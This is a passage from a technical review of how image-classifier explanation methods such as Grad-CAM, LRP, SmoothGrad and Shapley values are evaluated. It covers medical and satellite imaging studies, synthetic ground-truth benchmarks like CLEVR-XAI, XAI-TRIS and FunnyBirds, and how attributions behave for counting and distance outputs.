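Newer medical studies use vision transformers. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) fine-tuned four on microscope images of eight types of blood cell and on breast ultrasound scans. They compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout, a class-specific form of attention rollout. Each entry below gives Grad-CAM's score first and rollout's second.

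| Network | Blood cells: deletion (lower is better) | Blood cells: insertion (higher is better) | Ultrasound: deletion | Ultrasound: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| DINO | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Swin | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.50 |

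In Barekatain and Glocker's results, Grad-CAM does better on insertion but wins only half of the eight deletion comparisons. Rollout has the better deletion score for ViT and Swin on both the blood cell and ultrasound datasets. These results do not support their conclusion that Grad-CAM consistently outperforms rollout. The winner on deletion depends on the network and not on the kind of image, because each network has the same winner on both datasets.

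DINO with Grad-CAM had the best heatmap scores on both datasets, but DINO was the least accurate of the four networks on blood cells and nine percentage points behind Swin on ultrasound. Choosing it for its heatmaps would mean accepting more wrong diagnoses. The networks differ in size and design as well as pretraining, so the result doesn't show that DINO's label-free training makes a network easier to explain.

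### Compression, noise and deliberate attacks

Hospitals compress images and their scanners differ in contrast, so a usable heatmap should survive such changes. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten methods on skin lesions, cross-sections of the retina and children's chest X-rays, using four CNNs and four transformers. They lowered the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle noise. They also attacked the heatmaps deliberately, by searching for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

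$$\frac1{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\Phi_i(f,x')+\lambda\,L\big(x',f(x)\big),\qquad \max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\tfrac{2}{255}$$

$P$ contains the highest-scoring pixels of the original heatmap, so the first term pushes their attribution down. The second term, $L$, penalises any change from the original prediction. The limit of $2/255$ keeps the change to the image invisible. The search accepts an altered image only if the predicted class stays the same.

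The table shows how similar ResNet-50's heatmaps for skin lesions are before and after each change, using the same measure as the random-weights test. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps in a more complex way.

| Change to the image | Classifier's accuracy (0.91 before) | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
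| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Deliberate attack, 100 images | Same predictions | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Grad-CAM++ is more stable under ordinary changes and SmoothGrad under attack. Repetto and colleagues consider SmoothGrad the most robust method for CNNs overall, but its similarity is almost the same whatever happens to the image. SmoothGrad adds random noise to its input, so two runs on an identical image can give different maps. Much of the gap between 0.62 and 1 may therefore come from this noise rather than from changes to the image. Running SmoothGrad twice on the unaltered images would show how much.

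The drops under compression and speckle noise are also harder to interpret. The researchers applied these changes to every test image, and accuracy fell by 14 and 18 percentage points, so the network's predictions must have changed for many images. The heatmaps for those images ought to change too. The results under attack and for lower contrast, where accuracy hardly moved, are clearer evidence.

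On transformers, changing the similarity measure reversed the ranking of the methods. After JPEG compression of the skin images, AttnLRP, a version of LRP for attention layers, had a similarity of 0.76 on ViT, compared with 0.42 for the gradient-based method LibraGrad. On a measure that smooths the maps before comparing how attribution is distributed, AttnLRP scored 0.59 and LibraGrad 0.79. Results also varied with the kind of medical image. Under attack, AttnLRP's similarity on one medical transformer was 0.96 for retinal scans but only 0.53 for chest X-rays.

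A method that is stable under small changes to the image can still give different maps for two copies of a network. When Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice on pneumothorax images, SmoothGrad's maps for the two copies were the least similar of any method's, with a similarity of 0.176. The maps may differ because the two copies used different evidence. But SmoothGrad also did poorly in the single-deletion test on ImageNet, so its stability alone is a weak reason to recommend it.

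### Satellite images: evidence everywhere

An X-ray classifier may depend on a few hundred pixels, while a land-use classifier can often use half the image. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) worked out how this difference affects five common explanation methods, then tested them on three collections of satellite images in which one image can have several labels, such as "farmland" and "urban land".

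In a satellite image, every pixel belongs to some kind of land, so there is no background as there is in a photograph. Covering one corner of a large field leaves plenty of the field visible. In one example, a network was 90 per cent certain that an image showed farmland, and its certainty rose to 99 per cent after a black rectangle covered part of the fields. Occlusion would therefore have counted the covered part as evidence against farmland. With most of the picture black, the network was still 38 per cent certain.

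LIME has a similar problem. Most of its altered copies still contain enough field for a confident prediction, so the predictions barely differ and its linear model gives all superpixels nearly the same importance. Copies with most of the picture hidden would be informative, but LIME gives them the least weight when fitting the model because they are far from the original.

LRP has a different problem, caused by its conservation rule. Suppose farmland and buildings both have a score of 8, but farmland covers 8,000 pixels and buildings cover 1,000. LRP then gives farmland pixels an average of 0.001 and building pixels an average of 0.008, although the network predicts both classes with equal confidence. In a real image, Klotz and colleagues found maximum values of 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for urban land. Brightness in an LRP map therefore can't be compared between classes that cover different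 amounts of the image.

For Grad-CAM, the difficulty is several objects of one class. Let two aeroplanes each occupy $N$ of the $Z$ cells of a feature map, with gradients $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$. The weight of that feature map is

$$\alpha=\frac{N}{Z}(\nabla_1+\nabla_2)$$

and Grad-CAM applies it to both planes. If the gradients are 3 and 1, the first plane affected the score three times as strongly, but the map treats them alike wherever their activations are equal. Klotz and colleagues connect this to an earlier report of a scene with five planes in which Grad-CAM highlighted only one. The formula explains why the map cannot tell the planes' contributions apart, but not by itself why four of them should vanish, which must also depend on the activations.

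Images with bands beyond red, green and blue need a suitable value for "nothing there" in each band. Land always reflects some near-infrared light, and zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image, so filling every band with zeros creates a surface that cannot exist. To display the result, Klotz and colleagues follow common practice and add up the attributions across bands, but positive and negative values can cancel. If a pixel gets +3 from near-infrared and −3 from red, the sum is 0, and the map looks as if the network had ignored the pixel. Grad-CAM avoids this cancellation because it works on late feature maps that have already mixed the bands, so it cannot show which band mattered.

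Satellite images have no natural upright position, which makes testing easier. A forest is still a forest after a quarter turn, and the turn rearranges the pixels without altering their values. The test is to turn the image, compute its heatmap, turn the heatmap back and compare it with the original heatmap. This requires no outline or fill value. If the class score stays the same but the heatmap changes, either the network computes the score differently or the explanation method is unstable. Shadows are a small complication, because they fall on roughly the same side in most satellite images of one region.

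### Which scores still work from above?

*Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks* (Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos, 2021), the first broad comparison of explanation methods for satellite images, tested ten methods on two collections, BigEarthNet and SEN12MS. It found occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME the most interpretable and reliable, although none of the three gave detailed maps and only Grad-CAM was fast. Numerical evaluation is still unusual. Klotz and colleagues cite a review in which only 16 of about 200 papers on explaining satellite-image models used any numerical score.

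Klotz and colleagues first tested the scores themselves by adding noise to the images or to the network's weights. A reliable score should stay stable when the noise is too weak to alter the prediction, and change when the noise is strong enough to do so. The reliability column below shows the average over their three datasets, where 1 is ideal. The other columns show results for BigEarthNet, rescaled so that higher is always better.

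| Score | Kind | Reliability | Range of the five methods | Random heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change under noise | Robustness | 0.79 | 0.05–1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average change under noise | Robustness | 0.68 | 0.49–0.88 | 0.85 |
| Effect of random weights | Randomisation | 0.68 | 0.25–0.67 | 0.26 |
| Difference between two classes' maps | Randomisation | 0.60 | 0.23–0.81 | 0.96 |
| Entropy | Complexity | 0.63 | 0.20–0.52 | 0.00 |
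| Sparseness | Complexity | 0.57 | 0.35–0.60 | 0.07 |
| Removing segments step by step | Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.48–0.59 | 0.44 |
| Attribution against drop in score | Faithfulness | 0.56 | 0.61–0.73 | 0.39 |
| Relevant pixels inside the region, by region size | Localisation | 0.52 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.42 |
| Top pixels inside the region | Localisation | 0.51 | 0.48–0.50 | 0.47 |

Localisation scores fail when a class such as forest fills the picture, because every pixel is then inside the right region and every heatmap gets full marks. Across BigEarthNet, a random heatmap has 47 per cent of its top pixels in the right region, and the best method has 50 per cent. Complexity scores fail because they favour maps that highlight a small area, even when the right region is large. On a picture that was almost entirely forest, an occlusion map that covered all the trees got a sparseness of 0.08, while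 an LRP map that picked out one small area got 0.47.

Klotz and colleagues recommend the robustness and randomisation scores and advise caution with faithfulness, though they note that a reliable score is not necessarily valid. The last column of the table gives some reason to hesitate over this advice. On all three datasets, each of the four recommended scores ranks the random heatmap above at least one real method, and the score for the difference between two classes' maps ranks it first, since random maps for two classes naturally differ. Both faithfulness scores rank the random heatmap last on all three.

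Changing how segments are removed can also make faithfulness scores more reliable. On BigEarthNet, the reliability of the step-by-step removal score rose to 0.75 when Klotz and colleagues replaced segments with the average value and removed the least relevant ones first. When the most relevant segments were removed first, it was 0.64 with the average value and 0.61 with black fill, so the order of removal mattered more than the fill. Starting with the most relevant pixels works badly when similar evidence appears in many parts of the image. In one farmland picture, the network's confidence was still 98 per cent after 10 per cent of the pixels had been removed, and 64 per cent after half had been removed.

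Grad-CAM had the best average over all the scores and took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 29 for LIME. This agrees with Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos on Grad-CAM but not on LIME, which fell behind once the researchers kept only the most reliable score of each kind. On the step-by-step removal score, Occlusion came first of the five methods on ordinary colour images from DeepGlobe and last on ten-band images from BigEarthNet. This may be because zero is a worse fill for many bands than for three, but the two datasets also differ in resolution and in the network used.

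### One label for two fields

Filling removed pixels with black is also a problem in medical and satellite images, since black can mean air on an X-ray and an impossible surface in near-infrared. In both fields, the network may rely on evidence outside the marked region. For example, it may recognise a pneumothorax by the tube used to treat it, or ships by the sea around them. The marked regions are also uncertain, because radiologists disagree about edges and land-cover maps go out of date.

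Medical and satellite images differ in how much of the image contains the evidence. Hiding a small lesion can remove all the evidence for a diagnosis, but hiding the same number of pixels in a farm field removes almost none. Localisation scores are therefore a demanding test on lesions but almost uninformative on land use. An average mask is a strong baseline on chest X-rays because bodies line up, whereas farmland can appear anywhere in a satellite tile cut from a regular grid. X-rays also have a right way up, so the rotation check would show the network anatomy in an orientation it has never seen.

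Like satellite images, tissue slides have no upright position and much of their evidence is texture, but judging them takes a specialist, as it does with X-rays. An explanation method that does well on chest X-rays may therefore do worse on Patch Camelyon, a tissue-slide dataset, even though both are medical.

Grad-CAM performed best in both the chest X-ray study by Saporta and colleagues and the satellite study by Klotz and colleagues, but the two results are hard to treat as one finding about specialised images. On X-rays, it located findings better than the other methods but much less well than radiologists. On BigEarthNet satellite images, the share of its top pixels that fell inside the right region was three percentage points higher than for random numbers.

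## What do generated images with known answers reveal?

When a heatmap does not highlight the tumour on a scan, either the heatmap is wrong or the classifier relied on other parts of the image, and researchers usually cannot tell which. They therefore also test attribution methods on images they have generated or altered, so that they know in advance which parts matter. A record of these parts is called a ground-truth explanation, and it can come from the image, from the rule that assigns the labels, or from the model itself.

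### How a known answer can still be wrong

A program that draws a scene can record which pixels belong to which object, but not which objects a model uses. Someone who also sets the label rule knows which pixels carry information about the label, but the model may need only some of them. For example, one study used images of dogs and birds against backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. Its model was accurate on the background alone, so the study concluded that a correct heatmap should highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. A heatmap that highlighted the dog might therefore have been right.

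A model can also use pixels that carry no information about the label. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, one pixel contains the label plus some noise, and another contains only the noise:

$$x_1=y+n,\qquad x_2=n,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=y$$

The second pixel is unrelated to the label, but the model needs it to cancel the noise. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. In a photograph, a patch of background that reveals the lighting could play the same role.

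A heatmap that highlights $x_2$ can pass one benchmark and fail another, because researchers disagree about whether it should highlight that pixel. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, count the highlight as an error because the pixel has no association with the label. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate the truth about the data from the truth about the model, and want explanations to reflect the model. By that standard, highlighting $x_2$ is correct, since blanking it changes the model's output.

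### Known objects in rendered scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses pictures generated by the program behind CLEVR, whose drawn scenes also supply two of VTAB's structured tasks. Each picture contains 3 to 10 objects and comes with questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only the sphere matters for this question. Another question about the same picture has a different correct region, so a method can't succeed by always highlighting the same object. CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex questions, which may compare objects or ask about their positions.

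The researchers trained a Relation Network, which runs a small CNN over the picture and then uses the question to compare pairs of locations. It answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. They scored the heatmaps for the correct answers in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the attribution that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where $K$ is the object's size in pixels. If an object covers 400 pixels and 300 of the top 400 fall on it, the rank accuracy is 0.75.

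| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, large targets only | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
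| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the network could have used evidence outside the object, such as a shadow that may reveal its shape. They therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which is visible only on the object itself. The results hardly changed, with LRP at 0.87 and Grad-CAM still at 0.09. The order of the methods also stayed largely the same on complex questions. The researchers left out counting questions, partly because the network was less accurate on them.

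Grad-CAM's low score has at least two likely causes. It can't separate objects that trigger the same filters, as Klotz and colleagues showed with two aeroplanes. About two thirds of its attribution fell on no object, which suggests that its coarse grid also lowered the score. On large targets, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55.

Guided backpropagation did better than earlier tests had suggested it would. In those tests, its maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the network's weights. Dividing its two mass scores (0.58 by 0.72) suggests that about 80 per cent of the attribution on objects was on the right one. A method that only traced edges would have spread its attribution across all the objects. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomisation tests are too far removed from the actual prediction to be informative. But both findings could be true, because a map can highlight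 the right object even if the details inside it come from the image.

The scores also come from unusually favourable settings. Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of each method, and the best of ten ways to combine its colour channels, using the same ground truth they used to score it. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with an average-colour baseline but only 0.27 with a black one. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the noise level its inventors recommend. LRP came first with one set of propagation rules but performed very poorly with another. Nobody can tune a method this way on X-rays without ground truth. BIFOLD's *benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from a Berlin research institute, notes that Samek helped to develop LRP, so the method's first place also needs independent confirmation.

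### Known rules for combining shapes

XAI-TRIS, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues, varies the label rule. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels and contains a T-shaped or L-shaped block, or both, on a noisy background. In most versions, the program adds the shape pattern $a$ to the background $\eta$, with a weight $\alpha$ that sets how visible the shape is:

$$x=\alpha\,a+(1-\alpha)\,\eta$$

| Rule | Picture | Label |
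|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T at the top left or an L at the bottom right | Which shape is present |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it | Which shape is present |
| Moved and rotated | One shape anywhere, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees | Which shape is present |
| XOR | Both shapes in fixed places, each lighter or darker than the background | Whether the two shapes match in brightness |

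Under the XOR rule, neither shape alone determines the label. If $s_T$ and $s_L$ are $+1$ for a light shape and $-1$ for a dark one, the label depends on the product $s_Ts_L$, which is similar to the two-pixel function $x_1x_2$ in the first section.

Clark and colleagues used three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and grey ImageNet photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because it gives a pixel beside the shape similar noise to a pixel under it, so a network can subtract one from the other. They tested 16 attribution methods on up to three networks per rule. For comparison, they included four "heatmaps" made without the network: two edge filters, random numbers and the picture itself.

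No method was best in every test, and most did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which only marks edges, beat nearly every attribution method for both the XOR rule and the moved and rotated shapes, although the CNN classified those images perfectly. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which were designed partly to ignore suppressors, did well under the linear rule but poorly once the shape could move.

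The edge filter does well largely because the background is far smoother than the shape, so only the shape has sharp edges. A centred blob has the same kind of advantage on ImageNet. The attribution methods may also have lost points for highlighting suppressors that the network used. The definition of a suppressor is hard to apply consistently, because under the XOR rule a pixel of the T also has no association with the label on its own. Clark and colleagues count that pixel as important because it is part of the rule by construction.

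Comparisons between the rules are also less clear than they look, because the visibility of the shape changed together with the rule. The researchers adjusted $\alpha$ until the networks were at least 80 per cent accurate. On smoothed backgrounds, this gave a weight of 0.02 for the linear rule but 0.375 for moved and rotated shapes. Clark and colleagues advise taking the results for moved and rotated shapes "with a pinch of salt".

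### Photographs with a planted clue

Zhou and colleagues started from real photographs and removed the network's other routes to the answer. Their method has two steps:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species. Keep each label with probability $r$ and swap it otherwise. With $r=0.5$, the bird reveals nothing about the new label.
2. Alter part of every photograph whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue.

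A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$ and 200 test photographs, the chance that such a network reaches 95 per cent is about 1 in $10^{44}$. An accurate network must therefore use the alteration. The absence of an alteration is also a clue, so the correct region must include every place where an alteration could have appeared.

Zhou et al. trained 100 networks, 70 of which exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. None of the five attribution methods tested consistently placed its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, with 69 per cent of its attribution in that region, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a random map, since the region covered 40 per cent of the picture on average. SHAP was better at finding watermarks that were more visible, but people mostly need heatmaps to find artefacts they would otherwise miss.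 Heatmaps also tended to explain predictions based on a watermark's presence better than those based on its absence.

Expecting a score of nearly 100 per cent is probably too strict for some alterations. The design proves that the network needed the altered region, but not that it ignored the rest of the picture. A network may notice that a patch is too bright by comparing it with its surroundings, which then act as suppressors. This objection is weaker for a watermark, which a network can recognise without its surroundings.

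### Parts that the program can remove

Before their single-deletion test on ImageNet, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of generated images from which they could remove evidence without leaving a hole. A program draws each bird from a body and five parts, with 4 designs of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings. The researchers randomly chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. To remove the beak, the program redraws the same scene without it. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so incomplete birds are within the network's training distribution.

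The importance of a part is the drop in the class score when the program removes that part. Hesse and colleagues measure this drop for every network because the label rule does not determine how much a network relies on a given part, such as the tail or the wings. Only 50 of the 2,592 combinations of parts are species, so when one part is missing, the other four still identify the species in roughly 86 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on which part it is. A perfect classifier would therefore seldom need any particular part.

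The final score is the average of three dimensions. Completeness checks whether the highlighted parts are enough to identify the bird, and whether the map leaves out irrelevant ones. Contrastivity checks whether the map highlights different parts when the question is about a different species. Correctness compares the attribution $\mathrm{PI}$ within each part with the measured drops $\Delta$, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$:

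$$\mathrm{Correctness}=\frac12+\frac1{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho\big(\mathrm{PI}(x_n),\,\Delta(x_n)\big)$$

Unrelated rankings therefore get 0.5, not 0. The table gives the average of the three dimensions.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
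| LIME | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

LIME was about as complete as Integrated Gradients but did not show how much each part mattered, which explains its low average. The highest score among the 24 combinations of network and method was 0.90, for BagNet, which had also scored highest on the single-deletion test. Every method was weak on correctness. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may estimate relative importance poorly, or that one number per part is too simple to describe the network.

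Their ground truth also has the second limitation. Removing one part at a time and measuring the effect is a form of occlusion with a better fill, so it still misses redundant evidence.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues have extended the idea to black-and-white silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. They tested nine methods, six of them on the silhouettes, and report significant limitations. But silhouettes bring back the fill problem. An eye inside the head's outline is invisible in a silhouette, so blanking its pixels cuts a hole in the head instead of removing a visible part.

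### Models with known workings

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand, so there is no doubt about what each network does. Each one has a single simple behaviour and takes a few numbers as input instead of an image. The table shows the average squared error of four methods, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values, sampled | LIME |
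|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the inputs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| An input of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

As an example of the third behaviour, gradient times input assigns no importance to a heart rate of zero, even though that reading matters a great deal to a doctor. It likewise assigns none to a black ball in a photograph.

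Lee et al. used a fully known model, but they derived the expected attributions by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero, which favours explanation methods that do something similar.

Hand-built networks can also be harder to explain than trained ones. When one input cancelled another, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 on a trained one. The researchers suspect the hand-built network pushes gradients to exactly zero, whereas a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons.

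These tests are good at finding software faults. Lee and colleagues tested DeepLIFT, a method that passes back differences between a network's activity on the input and on a baseline. The version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9 on one hand-built network. They traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to probabilities instead of raw class scores, and correcting it reduced the error to zero. On photographs, the same fault might have been mistaken for a weakness of the method.

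XAI-Units also contains images of shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, but the networks for these are trained. When every background appeared equally often with every shape, three gradient-based methods placed about 95 per cent of their attribution inside the shape for a CNN and about 70 per cent for a vision transformer. The transformer may have used the background, or the methods may have explained it badly, and distinguishing between the two would require a model whose workings are known.

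### Do the usual scores agree with the known answers?

Researchers can also use known answers to test the scores used on real images. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed small coloured shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Wally?* books. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the scene could not reveal the class, and the networks were about 99 per cent accurate. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks and measured how closely each heatmap matched the shape. They then checked which of the usual scores rose and fell with this match, and repeated the exercise with the FunnyBirds score.

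Average Drop, which measures how much confidence the network loses when it sees only the highlighted parts, agreed least with the known answers on both datasets. A map that highlights the entire picture gets a perfect Average Drop. ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, did much better. Domeniconi and colleagues combined it with two other scores into a new one, ARCC:

$$\mathrm{ARCC}=3\left(\frac1{\mathrm{Coherency}}+\frac1{1-\mathrm{Complexity}}+\frac1{\mathrm{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

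Coherency measures whether the heatmap stays the same when the network sees only the highlighted parts, and complexity is the share of the picture that the map highlights. ARCC agreed best with the known answers on the new dataset and about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds. It may lead on the new dataset because the shapes there are small and its complexity term rewards small highlights, as did the complexity scores that failed on satellite images.

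### Do these tests rank the methods alike?

The tests agree on the order of only a few pairs of methods. Integrated Gradients beat gradient times input on CLEVR-XAI and on all three networks in FunnyBirds, and was at least as good on all the hand-built networks in the table above. But on the XAI-Units images with balanced backgrounds, gradient times input placed slightly more attribution inside the shape, by 0.6 percentage points for the CNN and 3.3 for the transformer.

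Grad-CAM's performance varies most between the tests. It came last on CLEVR-XAI, well behind gradient times input, but it beat gradient times input on every FunnyBirds network and narrowly beat Integrated Gradients on VGG-16. This may be partly because the tests differ in how they score attribution that spills over the edge of an object or part. CLEVR-XAI counts all attribution outside the object against the method. The FunnyBirds correctness score sums the attribution within each part and ignores attribution between parts, so blurring lowers the score less. The tests also use different networks, so the scoring may not explain the whole reversal.

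The other winners are hard to compare because the tests cover different methods. SHAP performed best on the altered photographs, but Zhou and colleagues did not test LRP or Integrated Gradients on them. Clark and colleagues tested all three methods on XAI-TRIS and could not name a winner.

### What failure and success allow one to conclude

If a method is supposed to show what any image classifier uses, it has to work in easy cases too, so one clear failure on an image with a known answer refutes that general claim. Whether it also refutes the narrower claim that the method works on photographs of dogs depends on the cause of the failure. Gradient times input will miss black areas in any image where black has the value zero, whether it is a drawing or an X-ray. Grad-CAM's trouble with several small objects should recur in satellite pictures of aeroplanes but matter less when one dog fills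 the frame.

An explanation method can also fail because of a quirk of the test. Clark and colleagues concede that a benchmark like theirs might lead people to reject a method that suits its purpose. The hand-built network with the cancelling inputs was also harder to explain than the trained version.

Suppose that 95 per cent of the methods that work on scans pass an easy synthetic test, as do 60 per cent of those that don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method works on scans by $0.95/0.60\approx1.6$, while a failure multiplies them by $0.05/0.40=1/8$. Failure is much stronger evidence than success, but only if methods that work on scans rarely fail the test. If a quirk of the test made 30 per cent of them fail, a failure would lower the odds by only a quarter ($0.30/0.40=3/4$).

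Some evidence suggests that a synthetic look is not a serious problem in itself. Hesse and colleagues tried using real photographs as backgrounds and adding textures to the birds' parts, but their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. In XAI-TRIS, by contrast, changing the background often changed the scores. More realistic backgrounds would also not make FunnyBirds resemble a retinal scan, where the evidence may be scattered and nobody can produce an image of the same eye without the disease.

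A method's success on synthetic scenes may also depend on settings that suit only those scenes. Integrated Gradients did well on CLEVR-XAI with a grey baseline, on images with a grey background. In a street photograph, no single colour represents the absence of an object, and in a scan the average colour may look like tissue.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on the images that people want to explain. A hospital could shuffle the diagnoses on its chest X-rays, plant a faint mark on those labelled positive, train a network on them and check whether the planned attribution method finds the mark. The test images keep their real anatomy and scanner noise. But the hospital would be testing the method on a different network from the one it uses for diagnosis, and a planted mark may be easier to highlight than a disease that spreads across both lungs.

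## What should be highlighted when the answer is a count or a distance?

Localisation scores need a correct region. That region is obvious when a question is about a single object, but for "How many objects are left of the grey cube?" it could be the cube, the objects to its left, or the empty floor where more objects might have stood. Arras and colleagues concluded that such questions have no unique set of relevant objects, so they made three masks for CLEVR-XAI. The dataset's software treats each question as a chain of steps, such as finding the grey cube, finding everything left of it and counting. The narrowest mask marks only the objects that the chain has to single out, here the cube. The next mask adds the last non-empty set in the chain, here the objects to count. The widest mask marks every object returned by any step, which may include other grey objects.

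None of the masks works when the answer is zero. If nothing stands left of the cube, for example, there are no objects to count. The masks leave out the bare floor there, although adding an object to it would change the answer.

### Dividing a count among the objects

Suppose a picture contains three objects, and a perfect classifier for "exactly three" outputs 1 if three objects are visible and 0 otherwise. Each object is one feature, and hiding it leaves clean background. The score rises from 0 for the empty scene to 1 for the full one. The Shapley value divides this increase among the objects, and each gets 1/3 because they are interchangeable.

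The score for "exactly two" is 0 for the full picture and 0 for the empty scene. There is no change to divide, so each object gets 0. Yet removing any one of them would raise the score to 1. The zero is an average of gains and losses:

| Object revealed | Change in "exactly three" | Change in "exactly two" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | +1 |
| Third | +1 | −1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 0 |

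Occlusion, which removes one object at a time from the full picture, gives each object a score of 1 for "exactly three" and −1 for "exactly two". Its map is more useful to someone asking why the classifier did not answer "two", because it shows that removing any one object would make that answer right.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) regard this kind of result as a fundamental flaw in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to an irreducible set of features that guarantees the prediction, and show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one. By their definition, all three objects are relevant to the answer "not two", because knowing about only two of them isn't enough to determine the answer. Their criticism is right if 0 is read as "not used", but 0 is correct as the object's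 share of the change in score.

The 0 also depends on what hiding an object means. Huang and Marques-Silva average over all possible values of the hidden features. If each hidden object is present half of the time, the expected score for "exactly two" starts at 3/8 and ends at 0, so each of the three objects gets −1/8. The result also depends on what the network outputs. If hiding an object removes it and the network outputs the number of objects, every object gets 1, whether there are three or ten. If the network instead gives each possible answer its own score, each of ten objects gets only 1/10 for the class "exactly ten".

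Absence is harder to show. "Exactly three" is true partly because there is no fourth object, but adding one would not make "at least three" false. On a picture of three objects, classifiers for these two labels agree no matter how many objects are hidden, so any method that only hides objects gives them identical heatmaps.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of another breed, but a heatmap can't highlight a missing snout. They propose computing the heatmap for "setter" on pictures of other breeds, where negative attributions mark the features that lower the setter score. They tested this on a small hand-built network that detects movement to the right without movement to the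 left. Ordinary heatmaps didn't show that leftward movement had to be absent, but heatmaps on other sequences did.

For counts, whether this remedy works depends on the attribution method. On a picture of four objects, occlusion gives each object −1 for "exactly three", which shows that there is one too many. The Shapley value gives each object 0, because the score is 0 for both the full and the empty scene.

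### The distance to the nearest object

Suppose a scene contains one object at distance 2 and another at 5, and a perfect network outputs the distance to the nearest object, or 10 if the scene is empty. The near object changes the output from 10 to 2 if it is added first and from 5 to 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average of −8 and −3, which is −5.5. The far object changes the output from 10 to 5 if it is added first and has no effect if it is added second. Its Shapley value is therefore −2.5, even though removing it from the full scene doesn't change the output.

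If $E$ is the output for an empty scene, the two values are

$$\phi_{\text{near}}=\tfrac12\big[(2-E)+(2-5)\big]=-\frac{E+1}{2},\qquad \phi_{\text{far}}=\tfrac12\big[(5-E)+(2-2)\big]=\frac{5-E}{2}$$

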